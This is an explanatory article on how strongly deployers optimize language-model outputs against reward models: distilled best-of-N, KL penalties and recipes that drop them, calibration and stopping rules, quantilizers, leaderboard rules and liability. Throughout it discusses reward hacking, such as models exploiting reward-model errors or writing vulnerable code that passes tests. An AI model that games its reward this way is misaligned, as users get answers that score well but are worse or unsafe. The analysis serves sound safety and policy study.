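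Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. Distillation loses this safety property. Because training changes the model's weights, the trained model may often write answers that the base model would almost never have written, such as very long ones.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match best-of-N without drawing more answers as N grows. The method estimates score percentiles from about 200 base-model answers per prompt, then uses reinforcement learning to bring the model's output closer to best-of-N. N is just a number in the loss, so raising it from 10 to 1,000 requires no extra computation. The estimate becomes less reliable at large N, because 200 answers cannot distinguish the 99.9th percentile from the 99.99th. In a summarization test with N = 100, this method came closer to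 real best-of-100 than the other training methods did, but still fell short of it. For one post, the starting model's summary scored 3.08, the trained model's scored 6.79, and the best of 100 scored 9.18.

Google DeepMind's *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly distils best-of-2, so it doesn't require choosing N. Taking the better of two answers from a model that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to taking the best of four from the original, so ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version draws three answers per prompt at each training step, one from the current model and two from a slowly updated copy of it. The model learns to imitate the better of the copy's two answers and receives a penalty if its own answer scores below both. Optimization strength keeps growing as long as training continues, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually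 over-optimizes the reward. Google used this method for several open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1.

### When training is cheaper than sampling

Gui and colleagues' dialogue experiment used 106,754 training prompts. Drawing 64 answers to each would mean generating about 6.8 million answers. If training on an answer takes as much compute as generating four, training on the best and worst answers to each prompt adds the equivalent of eight more. The total compute, excluding scoring, is then equivalent to generating about 7.7 million answers.

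Best-of-64 generates 63 more answers per query than sampling once. Training therefore takes less total compute after 7.7 million ÷ 63, or about 122,000, queries. A service with a million queries a day reaches that point in about three hours. For large N, the break-even volume is close to the number of training prompts and hardly depends on N, because preparing one training prompt takes about as much compute as answering one best-of-N query.

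At 0.02 cents per answer, the computation costs about $1,500. Staff time is likely to cost far more. If engineering and testing add $500,000, the break-even volume rises to 40 million queries, which the same service would reach in 40 days. A small company with 1,000 queries a day would need more than a century to break even, so it should keep sampling unless it can use a model someone else has trained.

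The calculation assumes perfect distillation. Gui and colleagues' model was trained to imitate best-of-N with eight samples, but its 85% win rate is what best-of-N would reach with between five and six. Even imperfect distillation has a large effect on competition. In the contest model, rivals stop adding samples when the next one costs more than it earns. After distillation, stronger optimization no longer raises the cost of a query, so rivals lose this reason to stop.

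### The KL penalty as a strength setting

Reinforcement learning can optimize a model just as strongly without imitating best-of-N. It usually maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. Tilting solves this objective with β = 1/λ. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is also the exact solution when the reward is the logarithm of the answer's percentile and β is 1/(N−1), so best-of-64 corresponds to a β of about 0.016.

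Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty a model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A small change in β can have a large effect. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04, or λ = 25, as a common value when a checker supplies the reward. Suppose a deployer uses the same value with a learned reward model whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ideal solution then raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations, about as much as best-of-100. Halving β to 0.02 raises it by five standard deviations, and best-of-N would need about two million samples to match that.

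No deployer would generate two million answers to a query, but changing a coefficient, β, in a training program takes almost no effort. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, derives that as β approaches zero, the ideal solution becomes maximization, with each lower-scoring output's probability shrinking to zero relative to that of the highest-scoring one. Real training may stop well short of this solution.

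The penalty hardly limits success when an exact checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.04, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^25, or about 72 billion. Even a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would then have a success rate above 99.99%. The penalty does preserve the base model's mix of correct answers. If 1% of the base model's correct programs contain a hidden vulnerability, writing only vulnerable programs would add 4.6 nats of divergence and lower the penalized reward by 0.18.

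*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β = 0, the objective does not depend on the base model. All mixtures of correct answers then score equally well, and training may end at any of them.

### Recipes that weaken or drop the penalty

Several published recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. They include *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and university researchers; *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral; and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a recipe that varies the penalty by subject.

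| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason given | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Learning long reasoning moves the model far from its start, so the restriction is unnecessary | 50% on AIME 2024 for the whole recipe, 30% for ordinary GRPO |
| Magistral | None | The model diverges anyway, and storing and running the reference copy costs computation | Nearly 50% improvement on AIME 2024 for the whole recipe |
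| Olmo 3 | None | Common practice that allows less restricted updates | No over-optimization or instability from removing it |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by subject | Different subjects benefit from different strengths | A weak penalty or none can improve mathematics |

None of these reasons is about competition, though better benchmark scores and lower training costs are both competitive advantages. The large gains for DAPO and Magistral do not show what removing the penalty contributed. DAPO breaks down its 20-point gain step by step and attributes it to five other changes.

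Direct comparisons show that removing the penalty has both benefits and drawbacks. In *APO* (2025), models that handle both images and text learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks without the penalty, but they forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general benchmarks. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a penalty of 0.01 gave the best overall result on a spatial reasoning test, 73.7%, ahead of both no penalty and a χ² penalty. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of translation, removing the penalty made responses longer as training went on, but much of the quality gain came before they had lengthened substantially.

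Forgetting can be avoided. Mistral reports that training on text alone maintained or improved Magistral's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions. A deployer has a commercial reason to prevent forgetting if it sells a general assistant, but may accept some if it sells a mathematics model.

Some recipes replace the fixed reference with a moving one. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) measures divergence from a recent copy of the model and periodically updates that copy. This limits how far the model moves in each stage of training but not its total distance from the original model, much as repeated rounds of best-of-2 can add up to best-of-1,024. The method kept more variety in the model's answers than GRPO, and the model gained more from extra computation at inference.

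### What limits strength without the penalty

Most of these recipes still use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of training but doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. DAPO sets the limit on increases at 28%, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.013 in one round and above 0.9 after 19 such rounds.

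The length of training is a firmer limit, and developers can stop when scores on a separate quality test begin to fall. The training data also run out of useful signal. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO draws 16 answers per prompt. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of the groups for that problem include a correct answer, so training is slow to make rare solutions more common.

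The most important safeguard in these recipes is the checker. DAPO avoids a learned reward model because of reward hacking and instead compares each final answer with a known integer. Mistral trained Magistral on programs with tests and on 38,000 mathematics problems with known answers, selected from about 700,000. But its checks were imperfect. When the available solutions to a problem mostly agreed but all failed a test, Mistral assumed that the test was wrong and changed it to match the most common output. If that output was wrong, training would reward the error.

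Training against a correct checker can also change any quality the checker doesn't test. In Mistral's early experiments, models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian in their reasoning, since doing so did not make the final answer wrong. Mistral added a small reward for using one language throughout. A vulnerability in a program that passes its tests can be harder to notice than mixed languages.

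Olmo 3 extends these rewards beyond mathematics to general subjects, where exact checks are harder to write. If a learned judge replaces the checker, the case for dropping the penalty is much weaker, because stronger optimization can again exploit the judge's errors.

### Training for later best-of-N

Deployers can also train a model for the sampling method they will use later. Ordinary training raises the average score of single answers, but best-of-N works well with a model whose best answers are excellent, even if many others are poor. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore optimizes the answer that best-of-N will select.

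In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) weight each training example by how much it will affect the final result. When they train for 64 attempts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time keeps 72% of its usual weight, and one it solves 10% of the time keeps less than 1%. They tested the method on the MATH benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows the chance that at least one answer is correct.

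| Training | 1 answer | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| For 64 attempts | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The standard errors are about two points, so only the gain at 64 answers is clear on its own. Still, the specially trained model needs about eight answers to match the ordinary model, so a deployer who has trained this way loses quality by returning to a small N.

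Li and colleagues make such training practical for a large N. They draw a small group of answers, measure the average and spread of the highest scores, and use a normal curve to predict the highest score among many more answers. Models trained this way beat GRPO-trained ones under best-of-N across several language models, reward models and datasets. However, the method predicts proxy reward, so if the highest scores are mostly errors, it trains the model to produce more of them.

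### How trained and sampled strength combine

When the same reward model guides both stages, the strengths of the two tilts add. In the sky example, training with λ = 5 and then tilting with λ = 5 at the time of use gives a total λ of 10, which raises the essay's share from 70% to 99%.

When best-of-N is used in both training and deployment, the sample counts multiply. If training reproduces best-of-64 exactly, picking the best of 16 answers from the trained model is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original. The output is 5.9 nats from the original model but only 1.8 from the trained one, so a deployer who measures from the trained model will greatly underestimate the total. Mild optimization has the same problem. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of the trained model's answers can make a harmful answer ten times as likely as it was under the trained model, and 640 times as likely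 as under the original.

In practice the combined strength may be smaller, because training often reduces the variety among the answers available for selection. The DAPO paper reports that ordinary GRPO produced nearly identical answers to some prompts, and choosing among those would change little. Selecting answers with a different reward model from the one used in training may reduce the harm from the combined strength, if it gives lower scores to answers that the training reward model overrated.

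### Testing trained strength before release

One argument for optimizing during training is that developers can test the result before release. Testers can draw single answers from the same distribution that users will receive. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, they need about 3,000 answers. Testing a best-of-64 service equally well takes 192,000, because each answer it returns is chosen from 64. A deployer can also change the sampling settings after testing, for example by passing the tests at N = 16 and switching to N = 256 the next day. The reward model can change too. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts it as an advantage that best-of-N can use an updated reward model immediately, without retraining the language model.

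But a deployer can also use best-of-n sampling with a trained model, and tests of single answers do not cover that combination. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000 and receives the highest score. A test of 3,000 single answers would have only a 3% chance of finding it, and best-of-64 sampling would make it 64 times as common. The argument for training therefore holds only if the deployer repeats the tests whenever it changes how it samples.

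Optimization is also harder to undo once it is trained into a model. If a deployer using best-of-N discovers that its reward model scores dangerous advice too highly, it can replace the reward model or lower N within hours, while a distilled model keeps the fault until the deployer retrains or withdraws it. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled the service and still had the old version. The developer of an open-weight model such as Gemma 1.1 cannot recall copies already downloaded, and anyone who has one can add best-of-N.

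## What can hold optimization strength down

Training can make a strongly optimized answer as cheap to produce as an ordinary one, so computing costs do not reliably keep optimization mild. Other limits restrict optimization strength directly. Some improve answers in ways customers notice, so competing deployers have a selfish reason to adopt them. Others reduce the deployer's sales, and someone outside the company will probably have to impose them.

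### Measuring where quality peaks

The most direct approach is to measure the hacking threshold and keep optimization strength there. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. Collect answers from the base model and give each one two scores, the proxy reward and a measurement of true reward. The second can come from a language model acting as judge, or from a better reward model that would cost too much to run on every query.
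2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u among the collected answers.
3. For a candidate N, add up true reward × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) over all the answers. The total is proportional to the slope of expected true reward as N increases.
4. Find the N that makes the total zero, and round it to a whole number.

The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. At N = 16 this boundary is the 94th percentile, so a larger N helps only if the answers above it are sufficiently better than those below. In the toy example where true reward is proportional to x^12 × (1 − x), the slope is zero at N = √156 (about 12.5), and HedgeTune would return 12.

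The condition is simpler for soft best-of-N, where the deployer raises λ until true reward and proxy percentile are no longer correlated among the returned answers. If the proxy is misleading from the start, the best λ is 0, which is equivalent to drawing a single answer.

Tuning λ this way produced the gain of about 10% in true reward over ordinary best-of-N in the synthetic test described earlier. That comparison holds N fixed, so a deployer might get part of the gain by drawing fewer answers instead. In the experiments with trained proxies, tuning N alone also avoided the decline.

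Calibration happens once, but it can need a lot of data. At N = 64 the result depends mostly on the top 1/64 of answers, and a calibration set of 1,000 contains only about 16 of those. Khalaf and colleagues could use about ten million scored answers because a reward model served as the ground truth. The calculation also finds only a point where the slope is zero. That point is the best setting if the curve has a single peak, but it could be a low point if the curve has several.

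A deployer that has raised N past the peak should still want to use HedgeTune. Lowering N saves money on every query and improves the answers, so a company whose customers can recognize quality doesn't need to be forced to do it.

### Stopping without known answers

HedgeTune chooses one N for all prompts, although the best N varies greatly between problems. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that sets N separately for each problem and needs no labels. As the answers arrive, the software fits two normal curves to their scores. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the curve for incorrect answers is wider, the top-scoring answer will eventually be an incorrect one, and the software uses the crossover formula to estimate how many answers that takes. It stops once it has drawn that many, but never before 32, because the formula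 is unreliable for small samples.

In the earlier example with an estimated crossover of 259, a deployer who had planned to draw 1,000 answers would save about three quarters of the cost by stopping at the crossover.

With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model that often led to reward hacking, the rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-N on the affected problems and used far fewer samples. It brought no improvement on problems where accuracy kept rising, and stopping early on those can only lose accuracy. A minimum of 32 samples is also too high for some problems. In the earlier calculation where accuracy peaked at N = 5, the rule would stop well past the peak.

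The rule avoids labels by assuming that the reward model scores correct answers higher on average. If incorrect answers instead have both the higher mean and the wider spread, every extra sample does harm. The software would then treat the incorrect answers as correct and, because the lower curve is narrower, never stop sampling. Yano and colleagues found such mix-ups rare with the reward models they tested and added a safeguard, but they say this case needs more work. They also developed the rule only for problems with verifiable answers.

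Deployers that charge a flat subscription have a good reason to adopt a rule that saves samples, but those that bill for every generated token would lose revenue by adopting it.

### Weighting several scorers

Wang and colleagues calibrate several scoring models together. Each candidate answer gets a weighted sum of the models' scores, and a softmax over these sums picks the answer. An optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward on a small calibration set. HedgeTune is essentially the special case with one reward model whose weight can't be negative.

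The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with four small language models. Each model in turn wrote the candidate answers, and all four scored them by the probability they assigned to the text. The researchers used 200 questions for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets of 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-N column uses whichever scorer did best in the test, which favours best-of-N slightly.

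| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best-of-N | Highest calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The gain is largest for the weaker models and vanishes for the strongest. Always taking the top candidate also beat sampling from the softmax for all four models, so calibration doesn't necessarily make selection milder.

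Calibration can lead to full maximization. Suppose the weighted sum favours the correct one of two possible answers by a normally distributed margin whose mean equals its standard deviation. Always choosing the answer with the higher sum is right 84% of the time. Sampling from the softmax is right about 70% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and nearly 84% if every weight is ten times larger. The optimizer would therefore keep raising the weights indefinitely, so Wang and colleagues include an optional penalty on large weights. If the scores are reliable, maximization is the best policy, and a calibrated deployer will end up maximizing.

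Calibration does hold strength down when the scores are unreliable. In a test on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, Wang and colleagues paired a model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When they lowered that accuracy to about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best non-negative weight on the reward model's scores was zero.

Their theory also suggests that a deployer should spend money on scorers with independent errors rather than on more scorers with correlated ones. If four independent scorers are each right 84% of the time, their combined score is right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined score is right 90% of the time, and adding more scorers with the same correlation can't raise that above 92%.

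### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. The prediction tends to be poor on unusual answers, and their method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. Training the network requires prompts but no known answers, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as the reward itself.

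The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy at N = 512. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

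The penalty raised peak performance and reduced the decline that followed, so a deployer would benefit from it even at a well-chosen N. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Some of the improvement may come from format, because the penalty favours typical answers, which follow the required format.

A method like this gives a deployer a reason to optimize harder. If quality at N = 512 is almost as good as at the peak, a deployer in a close race loses little quality by drawing more samples past the peak.

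### Separating computation from strength

In best-of-N sampling, N determines both how much computation the deployer uses and how strongly the selection optimizes the output. Two of the proposed methods control these with separate settings, so that extra samples no longer do harm.

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers and uses their scores to calculate a cut-off. It gives answers below the cut-off zero probability and multiplies the base probability of each answer above it by (score − cut-off)/β, so a smaller β means stronger selection. To draw from this distribution, it goes through the answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts.

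Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, and the best possible answer becomes ten times as likely. The average answer is at the 93rd percentile, as it is with best-of-14. Drawing 1,000 answers instead of 100 makes the cut-off more accurate but does not change the target.

The multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas an ordinary tilt's multiplier grows exponentially. This also saves computation. With β = 0.05, sampling takes on the order of 20 draws, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the corresponding tilt by the same accept-or-reject method could take e^20, or about 485 million.

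Sriraman and Block propose, on theoretical grounds, the quantilizer described earlier. Its parameter M sets the optimization strength, while N, the number of samples, sets only the precision. Using a limited number of samples lowers the guaranteed proxy win rate against the base model by at most 1/N, or 1.6 percentage points at N = 64.

It helps to set optimization strength separately from the number of samples. When rivals use best-of-N, every fall in the price of computation pushes them toward a larger N, and so toward stronger selection. With a fixed M or β, cheaper samples only make the selection more precise. To optimize harder, someone at the company has to decide to change the strength setting, and an auditor or a contract can refer to that setting directly.

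Deployers still have a reason to lower a quantilizer's cut-off. If customers judge outputs as the proxy does, a quantilizer that halves its cut-off wins 75% of comparisons with a rival that keeps the old one. The change also costs the deployer little more if it already draws many samples.

### What the safer methods cost

Huang and colleagues also tried their own method in the Phi-3-Mini experiment described earlier. The table shows its improvement over the base model's accuracy minus that of best-of-N with 8,192 samples, in percentage points.

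| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +6.5 | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +1.5 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-RM | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| ArmoRM | −0.7 | +4.9 | +5.0 |

Protecting against hacking never lowered scores by more than one point in these experiments. The only difference clearly larger than the margins of error is the gain on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model. The comparison favors the researchers' method, though, because they chose the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N.

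The advantage mostly disappears when N is well tuned. Sriraman and Block write that tuned best-of-N was mostly either more accurate or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues call the method overly conservative and likewise report that it struggles to beat tuned best-of-N for most models and reward models. Adam Block co-wrote all three papers, so he is partly judging his own earlier work. A possible explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that tuned best-of-N is already close to the theoretical optimum when answers are simply right or wrong.

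A deployer who can find the right N therefore has little commercial reason to switch to the safer methods. They are more attractive to a deployer who can't find it, or who expects to keep adding computation without measuring the peak again.

### Calibrating on the wrong judge

The label-free stopping rule relies on the reward model being right on average. The other methods need a trustworthy measure of true reward, at least to choose β, M or the size of a penalty. For a deployer competing for a leaderboard position, the leaderboard's own judge is an obvious candidate.

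Suppose true reward again peaks at the 92nd percentile, so that the best N is 12 or 13, but the leaderboard's judge gives higher ratings to confident essays and its ratings peak at the 99th. If those ratings follow x^99 × (1 − x), HedgeTune will correctly identify N = 99 as the setting that maximizes them. Using that setting would help the deployer beat its rivals on the leaderboard, but its answers would be worse, with an average true reward of 0.27 compared with 0.68 at the best N.

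Wang and colleagues warn that a misaligned calibration signal can amplify undesirable behaviour, so they stress using verified or otherwise trustworthy rewards. A deployer will follow that advice if its customers eventually discover how good the outputs are. Otherwise, it will calibrate on the leaderboard's judge, which is a better guide to sales. Calibration therefore corrects accidental overshooting but not overshooting that increases sales.

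It also misses rare harms. A failure that affects one returned answer in 1,000 has an 82% chance of never appearing among 200 calibration answers. The quantilizer has an advantage here because, once the deployer has chosen M, its cap on rare harms holds even for harms missing from the calibration data. This is the protection competition is least likely to supply, because customers give a deployer no credit for avoiding harms they never see.

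### Leaderboard rules and disclosure

Leaderboard operators can reduce the reward for drawing many samples by allowing one attempt per question or by capping the cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's highest GPQA score took 256 samples, at up to $246 per question. A $1 cap would have allowed only one sample of 64,000 tokens. Publishing the cost beside the score is a weaker measure, but customers could then see that the score comes from a setup they will probably never buy.

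Developers already disclose some of this voluntarily, but unevenly. Anthropic, for instance, gave the number of samples for GPQA but not for SWE-bench. Developers are happy to advertise a model's low cost but would rather not disclose that it needed 256 samples. Customers could treat missing figures as a bad sign, but only if they know which figures to expect.

Uniform rules avoid this problem if they have no loopholes. For example, Arena's "provisional" label doesn't apply to developers who test ten or fewer models in parallel. If the ratings of identical variants differ only by luck, picking the best of ten still inflates the rating about three quarters as much as picking the best of 27. There is little evidence that such rules change how deployers run their products.

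A limit on attempts also misses optimization done during training. A model trained to reproduce best-of-64 needs only one attempt per question, so it would comply fully. Disclosing N has the same weakness, since a deployer running best-of-4 on that model could report N = 4 when the total optimization is equivalent to best-of-256. A useful disclosure would also have to cover the reward model and the strength of training.

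Disclosure might even encourage harder optimization. OpenAI markets its parallel setting, ultra, partly by the number of agents it runs, and buyers could start to see a large N as a sign of quality. The auction for computation proposed by Artola Velasco and colleagues would pay for quality instead, but it too depends on measuring quality correctly.

### Liability for harmful answers

Liability makes the deployer pay for harm that customers never notice or that falls on other people. Suppose the base model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million tries and the reward model scores it highest. Each extra sample in best-of-N then adds almost one in a million to the chance of delivering that answer. If the harm costs $10,000 and a court makes the deployer pay one time in ten, each extra sample adds almost 0.1 cents to the expected legal cost.

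That liability cost is 50 times the lower computing cost used in the earlier contest, 0.002 cents. In the flat-fee version, where each query is worth 2 cents, two equal rivals would draw 333 samples each without liability and six or seven with it. Unlike the computing cost, the liability cost remains if a model is trained to imitate best-of-333 in a single attempt, because the model still delivers the harmful answer about 333 times as often as the base model and its developer still faces the claims.

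The effect of liability depends on how often victims can trace the harm and win. If the deployer pays only one time in 1,000, the legal cost falls to 0.001 cents per sample and the rivals return to about 222 samples. Small harms spread over many people are hard to litigate, and a slightly misleading answer may never lead to a claim.

Few deployers would volunteer for liability, but some may accept it in contracts with business customers who can measure failures. A deployer confident in its reward model could promise to compensate customers for certain errors, and a careless rival could not afford to match the offer.

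### Agreements among developers

The most prominent recent proposals for restraint concern training. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White reported in September 2026 that major developers had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November 2026, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

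Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one proposed for the law. This fits the contest model, in which a deployer that limits itself alone loses ground to its rivals, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for choosing a shorter wait.

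None of these measures limits N, λ or search width in a product. Outside testing could affect those settings indirectly if testers examined the product exactly as customers receive it and retested whenever the deployer changed its sampling. A wait between models could lead to stronger optimization, because a developer with no new model to release can still try to beat its rivals by optimizing the old one harder.

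A direct agreement on N would be hard to police. A rival can change N in minutes, and outsiders who see only the final answers would struggle to tell best-of-16 from best-of-64.
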